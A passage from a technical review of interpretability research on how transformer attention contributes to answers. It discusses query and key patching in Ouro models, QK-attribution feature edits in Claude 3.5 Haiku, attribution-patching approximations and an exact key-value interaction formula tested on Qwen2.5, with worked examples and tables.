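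The results also depend on which heads are patched. Wu and colleagues selected Ouro's 16 heads based on their response to pattern patches on separate prompts, then kept them fixed for the main tests. Without steering, D8L6 was already right 39.2% of the time, while Ouro was never right. Accuracy also measures only whether the right answer ranks first, so a patch could restore much less than 99% of the change in Ouro's logits and still produce almost every correct name.

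Wu and colleagues fine-tuned only one Ouro model for this task and could not confirm that its training data excluded the test graphs. Using the same scope of patch in the small models and Ouro, and reporting logits as well as answers, would show how much of the difference remains.

### Queries and values in the released Ouro models

In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) tested the released Ouro models without fine-tuning them. Their prompts stated which of four people had which box and what colour each box contained, then asked a question such as "What color is in Bob's box?" The first loop's answer was often wrong when the third loop's was right. Because every loop uses the same weights, Mu and Wang could take the queries at the last position from the third loop and insert them into the first, in every layer and head. This corrected 89.8% of such errors in Ouro-1.4B and 96.9%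 in Ouro-2.6B.

They also swapped queries between prompts in which the same person had different boxes, using four distinct answers to distinguish the possible effects. Both models most often gave the answer reached by following the donor's box in the recipient's prompt, 45.0% of the time in the smaller model and 48.0% in the larger. They gave the donor's own answer in only 13.3% and 8.2% of cases. In Ouro-2.6B, another 34.8% of answers matched the colour on the line where the donor's answer had been, so the queries may specify a position in the list as well as a box. With only B, D and E as possible answers, those cases would have counted as "other".

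Values mattered more in these experiments than Wu and colleagues' value patches would suggest. Inserting the third loop's keys and values for the two relevant facts into the first loop corrected only 26.2% and 33.2% of errors. But when Mu and Wang kept those facts' values fixed at their first-loop state in the later loops, the improvement from looping disappeared in both models. Some of that loss came from combining old values with new keys. In Ouro-2.6B, freezing the values alone lowered accuracy below its first-loop level, while freezing the keys as well preserved 41% of the improvement.

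The effect was much weaker on questions about natural text. Late queries corrected 33.6% of Ouro-2.6B's first-loop errors, compared with 19.4% for queries taken from an unrelated question. They had no clear effect in Ouro-1.4B. A swap designed to redirect Ouro-2.6B to a different passage produced the predicted answer in 27.7% of pairs, compared with 26.2% for an unrelated query.

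## Editing features only inside the attention scores of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Replacing a head's whole attention pattern, query or key can show that an answer depends on where the head reads, but not which information in the query and key made it read there. To study this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers at Anthropic split attention scores into small parts and edited one part at a time.

### What a graph with frozen attention leaves out

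Their method extends the attribution graphs that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). An attribution graph shows how a model arrived at its answer to one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, which are directions in the model's activations that a separately trained network identifies. Features often correspond to something a person can name, such as a mention of an aunt. The other nodes represent the prompt's tokens, the candidate answers and the errors left over when features are used to reconstruct the model's computation. Each edge gives one node's linear influence on a later one, so a feature's input is the sum of the edges that enter it. To make the edges linear, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with learned features and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. If the patterns could change,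 one feature's influence would depend on which others were active, so an edge would have no single value.

The graph therefore has the same limitation as a frozen-pattern run. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph for this prompt has a strong edge from features at the first "Sally" to that output. The edge shows that the model copied the name, but not why it attended to "Sally" instead of "visiting" or "sad". In the induction circuit, the first "Aunt" matters because it changes the key at "Sally", and a graph with frozen patterns has no edge for that influence.

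The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the option labelled B, but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues focused on prompts where this was not much of a problem, but they also found many where it made their graphs essentially useless.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

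Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, set out to explain the attention patterns as well. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the residual stream at each position as a sum of a few active features. If feature $f$ has direction $d_f$ and activation $z_f(i)$ at position $i$, the residual stream there is

$$x_i = \sum_f z_f(i)\, d_f + b + e_i$$

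where $b$ is a constant bias and $e_i$ is the error. Leaving aside normalisation and scaling, a head's score is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$. Writing $W_{QK}$ for $W_Q^\top W_K$ and multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_f \sum_g z_f(i)\, z_g(j)\; d_f^\top W_{QK}\, d_g \;+\; \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } e$$

Each term in the double sum is a QK attribution, the contribution of a pair of features, one at the reading position and one at the position being read. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the same expansion without the error terms. A hundred active features at each position would give 10,000 pairs, so Kamath and colleagues rank the terms by size and look at the largest.

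They also need to know which heads matter for a given edge in the graph. For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the part of the edge that passes through attention is

$$\sum_h z_s(j)\, z_t(i)\,\big(d_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s\big)\, A^h_{ij}$$

The term for head $h$ is its head loading. It is large only if the head attends to the source position and its OV part turns the source feature into something close to the target feature. The loadings therefore show which heads carry an edge, and the QK attributions help explain why those heads attended where they did.

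The formula covers only adjacent layers. The number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so Kamath and colleagues use features at every layer. With this choice, the edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only close to the prompt it came from.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that the features that attract a head's attention can differ from those it copies. In a poem example from *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), one of Haiku's heads attends from the word "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest QK attribution pairs a feature for the vowel sound of "gleam" with one for a line break after that sound, but the head's OV part copies only the line break.

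### Removing a feature from the keys

In the Aunt Sally sentence, a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" to the answer. Their QK attributions show a general match with names and a more specific match with aunt and uncle names. When the aunt is "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", the query feature for "Mary" also matches a key feature for the token after "Mary", as in the induction circuit. The match between aunt and uncle features contributes separately.

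To test this account, Kamath and colleagues chose heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads in the model. They scaled the aunt/uncle feature at "Sally", but only within these heads' QK calculation. Multiplying the activation of feature $g$ by $c$ changes the score from position $i$ by

$$\Delta s_{ij} = (c-1)\, z_g(j)\; x_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_g$$

The edit doesn't touch the heads' values, so it works like a pattern patch without a donor prompt.

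Removing the feature stopped the copying completely, and Haiku predicted generic names for aunts instead. Since it still predicted names, the edit had not simply broken the model. This is strong evidence that copying "Sally" depends on the attention this feature attracts.

The reason the edit had to cover so many heads is less clear. Kamath and colleagues suggest that when one head stops attending to "Sally", another in a later layer starts to. To test this, they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they were not editing, and then needed to edit fewer than half as many heads to produce the same effect.

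An unedited head that already attended to "Sally" can still copy it when its attention pattern is frozen. The reduction must therefore come from blocking changes in the other heads' patterns, which on balance had been restoring the answer. Nanda suspected that backup heads in GPT-2 small respond this way, and the Haiku experiment supports the idea in a much larger model.

Editing more heads can block the compensation too, because a later head can't attend to "Sally" using a feature missing from its key. Some of the original 3% to 10% of heads may therefore have done little before the edit. The smaller number found with freezing is probably a better estimate of how many heads carried the name in the intact model.

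Even that number covers several heads, which fits earlier evidence that heads carry out computations jointly. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained networks of learned features to imitate an attention layer of an 18-layer model. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the networks usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy.

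Kamath and colleagues left a closer study of compensation to future work. They compared how many heads were needed for the same effect, which doesn't show how much of the logit difference compensation restores.

Edits to queries can also change an answer. Asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), Haiku answers "grand" (big). When Kamath and colleagues suppressed features for "opposite" on the query side, the model predicted "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing features for adjectives on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. For the question about the war, they weakened the "correct answer" features in the keys of option B and added them to another option. The results supported their account of how answer-copying heads choose an option.

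### Whether a banana is yellow

Haiku responds "Yes" to "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if the colour is changed to red. Kamath and colleagues found that two groups of heads seem to compare the colour word with "banana" through their attention scores. At the colour word, the concordance heads attend to "banana" if the colour fits and write features for a plausible statement, while the discordance heads attend to it if the colour doesn't fit and write features for a false one. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

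As with the names in Nanda's prompts, "banana" comes before the word that differs, so a head can change what it takes from "banana" only by changing its attention weight. The QK attributions are consistent with this, since pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, while pairing "red" with "banana" does the reverse.

Kamath and colleagues then edited the queries of both groups of heads in the yellow prompt, weakening one "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even at moderate edit strengths. The rest of the model still received the original representation of "yellow". The change in the answer therefore began with where these heads attended, although later heads and MLPs could respond to their outputs.

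Changing "No" to "Yes" took a stronger intervention on the concordance heads than changing "Yes" to "No" took on the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement has to pass several checks before the model accepts it, but one failed check is enough to reject it. A person can likewise reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without doing the multiplication.

Haiku may also have been more confident in its "No" than in its "Yes", in which case reversing the "No" would take a stronger intervention even if both groups of heads worked the same way. The logit differences before the edits would help distinguish these explanations. Kamath and colleagues report the asymmetry alongside tests in which they scaled the heads' outputs, and scaling even one head's output could flip the answer. The asymmetry may therefore reflect what the heads output as well as where they attend.

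The same heads behave similarly on "18+5=23" and "18+6=23", so they don't respond only to colours. But all of these results are case studies, and they don't measure how much of Haiku's behaviour depends on changed attention. Ameisen and colleagues had concentrated on prompts where attention was not the main part of the explanation, and Kamath and colleagues looked at several where it was, so neither selection shows how common such prompts are.

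An explanation based on a few prompts can also miss the limits of what a head does. Luger and colleagues found a head in Haiku that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Individual attributions suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

### A score is not an attention weight

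A QK attribution explains a score, but because of the softmax, the attention to a position also depends on the scores of the other positions. Suppose "Sally" has a score of 4 in some head, and one feature pair contributes 2 of it. If the only other position has a score of 0, removing the pair lowers the attention to "Sally" from 98% to 88%. If the other position also has a score of 4, removing the pair lowers the attention from 50% to 12%, even though the attribution is still 2.

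Some attributions can't affect the attention pattern. The product of a query feature and the constant key bias cancels in the softmax, like the key biases that Namazifar and colleagues studied. The product of the query bias and a key feature can affect the pattern, because key features differ between positions. Kamath and colleagues found that a term of this kind makes the Aunt Sally heads attend more to names in general.

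A head can also attend to one position because the scores of the others are low. Luger and colleagues studied such a head using 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others. After subtracting averages, a country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities (a mean cosine similarity of −0.47) and was almost unrelated to those of foreign cities (0.01). The attributions for the foreign city alone might therefore reveal little about why the head attends to it.

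Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They can list negative attributions for the other positions, but have to find the important ones by hand. The limitation affects their explanations more than their interventions. They edit the features before the softmax, which then recomputes the weights for every position, and they measure both the resulting attention and the answer.

### Attention that an edit can create

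An edit that moves attention and changes the answer still doesn't prove that the model normally uses that route. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show how patching part of a residual-stream vector can raise attention even if patching the whole vector would not. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the donor's and the recipient's vectors at a position, and let $a$ be the direction in which a later head's score for that position rises fastest. To first order, patching the whole vector changes the score by $a\cdot\Delta$. Patching only the part along a direction $d$ of length one changes it by

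$$(a\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

The largest possible value is $\tfrac12\,(a\cdot\Delta + \lVert a\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert)$, which the patch reaches when $d$ lies halfway between $a$ and $\Delta$.

For example, let $\Delta = (2, 0)$ and $a = (0, 4)$. The prompts differ only in the first coordinate and the head's score depends only on the second, so the whole patch leaves the score unchanged. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $a$ is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and patching along it changes the vector by $(1, 1)$. This raises the score by 4, enough to increase an attention weight from 2% to 53% if the other scores stay fixed. The score rises because the patch changes the second coordinate, which was the same in both prompts.

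Repeating both patches with all later attention patterns frozen shows how much of each effect depends on changes in those patterns. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this for a movie review, using Qwen2.5-0.5B and directions trained to produce the donor's answer. At the verb in layer 10, patching the whole vector produced 9% of the effect of changing the entire prompt, while patching the learned direction produced 86%. With attention frozen, patching the learned direction produced only 9%.

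In six small models, patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 places. Freezing attention removed 58% of the summed excess but only 10% of the whole-vector patches' summed effect, so much of the excess came from changes in attention that the whole-vector patches did not produce. Freezing removed a larger share of the learned directions' effect in some grammatical tasks than in others.

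The formula explains how this can happen, but it doesn't explain every case. It applies to the first layer that reads the patched vector, but in the movie review the main rise in attention came later. At the model's final vector, the learned direction produced almost three times the effect of changing the whole prompt. No attention follows that vector, so freezing removed none of the excess.

The features in Haiku came from autoencoders trained to reconstruct activations rather than to change answers, so the problem is less likely there but still possible. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that two untrained directions produced about the same effect as the whole vector, but the direction halfway between them produced 2.11 times as much. Kamath and colleagues also scaled their edits by different amounts, some of them negative, and strong edits can give a head queries or keys that no ordinary prompt produces.

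Freezing the edited heads' patterns can't show whether Haiku normally uses this route, because the edits enter only through the attention scores and freezing would remove their whole effect either way. A better test would take the two groups' complete queries at the colour word from the red banana prompt and insert them into the yellow one, as Gandikota and colleagues did with queries in their image task. If the inserted queries moved the heads' attention in the same way as the edits and changed the answer to "No", the route would work with queries that the model produces on its own. If only the edited queries did so, the edit would probably have created the effect.

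## Editing keys and values together in Qwen2.5: when separate estimates do not add up

A patching experiment runs the model once for every patch, so the compute it needs grows with the number of places to test. The 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Researchers therefore often estimate the effects of patches from gradients, as Cheng and colleagues did for the edges in their steering circuits. The usual estimates treat each change separately, and they can be very inaccurate when a head's attention pattern and values change together.

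### Many estimates from one gradient

Nanda introduced the standard method, attribution patching. It assumes that the logit difference $m$ changes in a straight line as an activation moves from its recipient value $a^0$ to its donor value $a^1$:

$$\widehat{\Delta m} = (a^1 - a^0)\cdot \nabla_a m(a^0)$$

The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, then makes one backward pass through the recipient run. This pass gives the slope of the logit difference with respect to every activation, so estimating another patch takes only a subtraction and a multiplication. Nanda estimated that, for a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, this reduces the computation by a factor of about 30,000 compared with patching every head at every position.

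When he tested the method on the name task in GPT-2 small, the estimates were good for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. He recommended using the method to find candidates to test with real patches, and warned that it ignores interactions and can fail when an important attention weight starts close to 0 or 1.

### When the softmax is flat

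Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the first has a score 6 higher than the second, which gives it an attention weight of 0.998. A patch to the first key lowers that position's score by 8, so its weight falls to 0.119, a drop of about 0.88. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, with a slope of only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a drop of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, about 1/45 of the actual drop.

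In the opposite direction, starting from 11.9%, the slope is 0.105, and the predicted rise of 0.84 is close to the actual 0.88. The error therefore depends on which run supplies the gradient. A head that starts with almost no attention on a position causes the same problem as one that starts with nearly all its attention there. Tanyel and Ayvaz give the rule of thumb that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.1%.

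Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia-12B with a pair of prompts about Barcelona and Beijing and found many queries and keys with large real effects but low estimates, often where the patch changed an attention weight a lot. Underestimates matter most in this kind of search because researchers run real patches on the components with the highest estimates. This exposes any overestimate, but they may never test a component whose estimate is near zero.

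Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax. For a query patch, it combines the donor's query with the recipient's keys, works out the new weights exactly, and only then applies a gradient:

$$\widehat{\Delta m} = \sum_j (A^1_j - A^0_j)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial A_j}$$

In the example, the correction would use the true drop of 0.88. Correcting all the queries and keys this way takes less compute than two extra runs of the model, and it accounted for most of the improvement on the Barcelona prompts.

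AtP\* also deals with effects that nearly cancel. If a component helps the answer by one route and harms it by another, a small error in either estimate can make the sum far too small. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass with one layer's contribution blocked each time, which disturbs the cancellation.

Recomputing the softmax doesn't help when several positions hold the same content. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and values (1, 1, 0). Removing either of the first two positions moves its attention to the other, so the output stays at 1 unless both are removed. The gradient of zero is correct for each single patch, but patching one position at a time doesn't measure their combined effect. To address this, Edin and colleagues flatten the softmax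 during the backward pass so that positions with different values affect the gradient.

### The exact response of one head

AtP\* estimates a key patch with the values held at their original content. Huang and colleagues asked what happens when both change. If an edit changes the score of position $j$ by $d_j$, the new attention weights are

$$A^1_j = \frac{A^0_j e^{d_j}}{\sum_m A^0_m e^{d_m}}$$

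With these weights, the pattern, value and interaction terms of the four-run comparison add up to the exact change in the head's weighted sum of values. The interaction term is $\sum_j (A^1_j - A^0_j)\,\Delta v_j$, where $\Delta v_j$ is the change in the value at position $j$. The formula holds for edits of any size because it doesn't use a linear approximation of the softmax. To predict the effect on the answer, Huang and colleagues multiply the change in the weighted sum by the head's output matrix and then by a single gradient, which approximates the effect of everything after the edited layer.

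The retrieval prompts show why the last term could be large. Each prompt lists eight records, such as "Entity 06: B", and asks for the label of one entity. The donor prompt moves the entity numbers to different records and flips every record's label. In one pair that asks about Entity 06, the third record is "Entity 03: A" in the recipient and "Entity 06: B" in the donor. The recipient's own Entity 06, also labelled B, is in the sixth record.

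Imagine a head that finds a record by its entity number and copies the label, with A counting as +1 and B as −1. It gives the sixth record 0.95 of its attention and the third 0.05, so its output is −0.90. Now edit the third record:

- With the donor's keys alone, both records appear to match the question. The head divides its attention equally between A and B, and its output rises by 0.90.
- With the donor's values alone, the third record says B, but the head hardly reads it. The output falls by 0.10.
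- With both, the head divides its attention between two records that say B. The output again falls by only 0.10.

Adding the two separate effects predicts a rise of 0.80, but editing keys and values together produces a fall of 0.10. The difference, −0.90, is the interaction that the sum leaves out.

### Predicted and measured effects

Huang and colleagues tested the formula at layers 14 and 21 of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and at layer 18 of the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Besides retrieval, they used a sentiment task in which the prompt contains eight labelled example sentences from film reviews and the donor flips the labels. This gave six settings, each with 32 pairs of prompts. For each record or example in turn, they replaced the stored keys, the stored values or both, as read from the last position, and let the model finish its computation. They also tried two weaker versions of the joint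 edits in one setting, for a total of 5,120 interventions. They measured how much each intervention changed the logit of A minus the logit of B.

The next table compares five ways of predicting the effect of a joint edit on the imaginary head, where the true change is −0.10. The last column gives each method's mean absolute error for retrieval at layer 21 of the larger model.

| Prediction | Terms included | Imaginary head | Error in Qwen2.5-1.5B |
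|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | None | 0 | 0.098962 |
| First order | Pattern term from the softmax slope, value term | 0.18 | 0.112774 |
| Separate | Exact pattern term, value term | 0.80 | 0.107864 |
| Quadratic | As above, with an approximate interaction | 0.52 | 0.087683 |
| Exact joint | All three terms | −0.10 | 0.007844 |

In this setting, adding the separate estimates did worse than predicting that the edits had no effect. The same happened at layer 21 on the sentiment task, where the first-order estimate also had a lower error than the separate one (0.090 against 0.110). The imaginary head suggests that repairing the softmax can make a joint prediction worse because it restores the full effect of the new keys on the old values but leaves out the interaction that cancels it.

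The quadratic version adds only the leading part of the interaction. It computes this part from the slope of the softmax, so it still has the original problem in regions where the softmax is flat.

Including the whole interaction reduced the error by 89.3% to 99.6% compared with adding separate estimates. Running the key-only and value-only edits also gave Huang and colleagues a direct measurement of the interaction in the model's answer:

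| Setting | Mean size of joint effect | Mean size of interaction | Error, separate | Error, exact joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, retrieval, layer 18 | 0.00152 | 0.00104 | 0.00104 | 0.000004 |
| 0.5B, sentiment, layer 18 | 0.00788 | 0.00309 | 0.00310 | 0.000026 |
| 1.5B, retrieval, layer 14 | 0.00828 | 0.00332 | 0.00334 | 0.000082 |
| 1.5B, retrieval, layer 21 | 0.09896 | 0.11582 | 0.10786 | 0.007844 |
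| 1.5B, sentiment, layer 14 | 0.01227 | 0.00331 | 0.00319 | 0.000342 |
| 1.5B, sentiment, layer 21 | 0.10853 | 0.11001 | 0.10962 | 0.004510 |

In every row, the error from adding the separate estimates is close to the size of the interaction, so leaving out the interaction probably accounts for nearly all of the error. An earlier run at layer 21 supports this. The predictions were off by about 0.006 when only the keys changed and 0.002 when only the values changed. When both changed, adding the separate estimates gave an error of 0.082, while the exact formula gave 0.004.

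At layer 21, the interaction is larger on average than the joint effect. This can happen only if the interaction opposes the separate effects in at least some of the edits, as it does in the imaginary head. At layer 14 of the same model, with the same prompts, the interaction's average size is 40% of the average joint effect for retrieval and 27% for sentiment. Heimersheim and Nanda's advice that most patching effects are linear and additive in logits is a poor guide to the joint edits at layer 21.

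The omission also affects which edits look important. In the earlier run, Huang and colleagues used each method to pick the two most influential of the eight records. The separate estimates identified 66% of the right records, while the exact formula identified 97%. The separate estimates also gave the wrong direction for 16% of the edits, compared with less than 1% for the exact formula.

Interactions can arise within the QK part too. Qwen models encode position by rotating pairs of numbers in each key, some pairs quickly and others slowly. Huang and colleagues shifted the fast pairs, the medium pairs and then both. The changes in the scores add up exactly, but the changes in the heads' outputs don't, because all the scores pass through one softmax. For a shift of 16 positions, the interaction was 3% to 9% as large as the combined response, depending on the task and layer; for 128 positions,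 it was 16% to 27%.

### Where the exact formula stops being exact

The formula is exact only up to the output of the edited heads. The gradient that carries the change through later layers is still a straight-line approximation, and it gets worse as the edit gets stronger:

| Strength of the edit | Error, quadratic | Error, exact joint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000237 | 0.000173 |
| 0.5 | 0.013071 | 0.002330 |
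| 1.0 | 0.087683 | 0.007844 |

These figures are again for retrieval at layer 21 of the larger model. The two predictions differ little at a tenth of full strength. At full strength, the exact formula's remaining error is about 8% of the average effect.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the later network, so local repairs such as AtP\* are incomplete. They found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature and almost unrelated to it. Their correction uses the whole network's curvature in the direction of the patch, and it reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B.

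Huang and colleagues removed most of the error with a local formula, which seems to conflict with this, but they studied different edits from Zhang and Wang. Zhang and Wang argue against local corrections using MLP neurons, whereas an edited key feeds directly into a softmax, and the resulting attention weight multiplies an edited value. Zhang and Wang also correct patches to only one component at a time. They note that joint patches add cross terms between components, which their method leaves out because measuring them all would take too many computations. The interaction between a head's keys and values is such a cross term, and Huang and colleagues' formula captures it with little computation.

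In Qwen2.5, very little of the interaction seems to come from later layers. The interaction predicted at the edited heads correlated with the interaction measured in the answer at 0.997 or higher in all six settings. This is good evidence that the formula identifies the source of the mismatch, at least for edits read by one position in one layer. Later layers could contribute more if many positions read the edit or if the edit were in an early layer.

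A 93% reduction in error measures how much better one prediction is than another, not how much of the behaviour the interaction produces. The edits are also far from typical, because the retrieval donors change both the entity a record names and its label. A prompt pair that changed only one of these might produce a much smaller interaction.

The smaller model's results need particular caution because it answered only 47% of the retrieval questions correctly, about chance, while the larger model answered 97%. We therefore can't learn much about how a model retrieves a label by editing the smaller model's keys and values. The largest reduction in error, 99.6%, comes from the smaller model on these questions, where the average joint effect was under 0.002 logits.

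### Ways to report the interaction

Researchers who want to say how much of an effect comes from attention have to decide what to do with the interaction. For the imaginary head, whose output changes by −0.10 in total, the choices give very different answers:

| Treatment of the interaction | Pattern | Values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported separately | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| Split equally | 0.45 | −0.55 | |
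| Counted with the values | 0.90 | −1.00 | |
| Counted with the pattern | 0 | −0.10 | |

The last two rows correspond to the two patch directions. Inserting the donor's pattern into the recipient run gives 0.90, because the head starts reading a record with the opposite label. Removing the donor's pattern from the donor run changes nothing, because both records in that run are labeled B and the head reads the same label either way.

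The equal split hides the fact that the new pattern has a large effect with the old values and none with the new ones.

Some gradient methods use a version of the equal split. Edin and colleagues explain it with a number $x$ that feeds both a query, $4x$, and a key, $5x$. When $x$ is 3, the score is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting $x$ to zero lowers the score by 180, but the gradient-based estimate of the drop is 360 because it includes the change once through the query and again through the key. They halve the gradient wherever two such quantities are multiplied, including where attention weights multiply values. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) lists the same halving rules.

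Halving gives the right total here because the comparison is with zero. If $x$ falls only from 3 to 2, the score drops from 180 to 80, a loss of 100. The ordinary gradient predicts a loss of 120, and the halved one predicts 60. The rule may still rank components well, and Edin and colleagues' full method led a benchmark for finding circuits, but the rule's scores do not measure how much of an effect each component contributes.

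Reporting the interaction separately keeps the most information, since the other rows of the table can be derived from the first. Averages over many prompts are more useful when they include the interaction's sign as well as its size. Huang and colleagues report mean sizes, which show that the interaction is large at layer 21 but not how often it strengthens or cancels the combined effect.

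## How the split changes with prompt order and with the model

The experiments on refusals, graphs and retrieval differ in task, model and type of patch, so comparing them can't show why attention mattered more in some than in others. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) helps by making a narrower comparison. It keeps the model and the question the same and changes only the order of the symbols in the prompt.

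### The same symbols in four orders

The model, Pythia-410M, has 24 layers with 16 heads each. The prompt contains 200 letters, each B or C, followed by 50 copies of A and a request to choose the word "various" or "successful". Neither word is the right answer. Li and colleagues measured how much the logit difference between the two words changes when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150 and the number of Cs falls from 150 to 50. They call this change in logit difference the count effect.

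In the FRONT ordering, all the Bs come before the Cs, and in BACK, all the Cs come first. INTERLEAVE alternates the two letters until one runs out, then puts the surplus at the end. RANDOM shuffles the Bs and Cs.

For each ordering, the researchers searched for a small set of heads whose outputs at the last token carry the count effect. They scored a patch by comparing the change it produces, $\Gamma$, with the count effect, $\Delta$:

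$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

A match score of 1 means the patch reproduces the count effect exactly, and a patch that does nothing scores 0. Unlike recovery, the match score also falls when a patch overshoots, so a patch that produces 88% of the count effect and one that produces 112% both score 0.88. The main scores are averaged over both directions of patching, from the prompt with 150 Bs into the one with 50 and the reverse.

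After choosing the heads, Li and colleagues patched only the attention patterns of some of them, or only their OV content:

| Ordering | Count effect | Heads tested | Match, patterns only | Match, OV only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONT | 0.239 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| INTERLEAVE | 1.659 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| RANDOM | 3.184 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| BACK | 1.965 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

The OV-only patch scores higher in three of the orderings. In BACK, both patches have a substantial effect, and the pattern patch scores slightly higher.

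### Why 0.35 and 0.88 are not shares

The two FRONT scores come from separate patches, each compared with the full count effect, so they need not add up to 1. Their sum is 1.23, while patching the same head's whole output scores 0.97. Li and colleagues state that the split scores are not an additive decomposition of the effect.

The two split scores could add up to more than the full effect because the later layers' response levels off, so that each partial change produces most of the effect by itself. The interaction term may not explain the excess. If the split scores average both directions, as the main scores do, each already includes half of the interaction, and the two changes in the head's output add up to the whole change. Overshooting can't explain the excess either, because it only lowers a match score. Li and colleagues don't report the two directions separately for these patches,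 so this explanation remains a guess.

In INTERLEAVE, patching the whole outputs of the three heads scores 0.91, about the same as patching their OV content alone. In BACK, the three heads tested appear to be the first three that the search selected. Patching the whole outputs of those three scores only 0.40, less than patching either their attention patterns or their OV content alone. Either the changes in pattern and content partly cancel, or the researchers set up the two tests differently. Overshooting is unlikely, because the whole-output score rises steadily as the search adds heads, from 0.17 with one head to 0.76 with twelve.

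A match score also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If no patch overshoots, the pattern patch moves the logit difference by only about 0.08 in FRONT (0.35 × 0.239), compared with 0.20 in INTERLEAVE, where its score is much lower, and about 1.4 in BACK. The FRONT result also comes from only one head and one pair of prompts, since that ordering allows only one string for each count. Random heads from the same layers scored below 0.08 when Li and colleagues patched the heads' whole outputs, but there is no such control for the split patches.

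### What the order changes

With these prompts, a head could easily write something different while giving every position the same weight, as in the example of the Colosseum and the Louvre. In FRONT, for instance, raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 changes the middle 100 of the 200 letters from C to B and leaves the rest unchanged.

A head's total attention to one type of token can rise while its attention pattern stays the same, if more positions hold that token. When the number of Bs rises, the FRONT head's attention to Bs minus its attention to Cs increases by 0.42. A head that always spread its attention evenly over the 200 letters would show an increase of 1.0, so the 0.42 increase is not by itself evidence that the FRONT head changed where it looks.

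In BACK, the same 100 positions change from C to B and only the order of the two blocks is reversed, so the number of changed letters doesn't explain why BACK is different. The difference may come from the heads. The FRONT test used one head in layer 10, while the BACK test used heads in layers 13, 19 and 20 that appear in none of the other tests. The results therefore can't show whether a given head relies more on its pattern when the order changes, or whether the new order brings in heads that work differently.

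Li and colleagues also selected heads on one prompt order and patched their whole outputs on the other. The 12 heads selected on BACK scored 0.96 on FRONT, while the single head selected on FRONT scored only 0.13 on BACK. Since the BACK heads can reproduce the effect in both orders, running the pattern and OV patches on them in both would show whether order alone changes the split.

Li and colleagues also patched whole head outputs in GPT-2, Qwen3-4B and other Pythia models, but report the split only for Pythia-410M.

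### Blue strawberries in five models

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) compared five vision-language models in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, using pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. The right answer to "What color is this strawberry here?" is blue, and to "What color is a strawberry usually?" it is red. For each model, they kept only the pictures on which it answered both questions correctly, which left between 73 and 212 out of 467.

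They intervened on whole head outputs at the last token. They patched each head's output from the run with one question (the donor) into the run with the other, and picked out the 2.5% to 4.8% of heads with unusually large effects. They then zeroed the outputs of all the heads that had moved the answer towards the donor's. This changed 68% to 96% of the answers about an object's usual colour, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about its colour in the picture.

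These results are good evidence that the heads matter for answers from general knowledge. They can't show whether the heads act through their patterns or their values, because each intervention changes patterns and values together.

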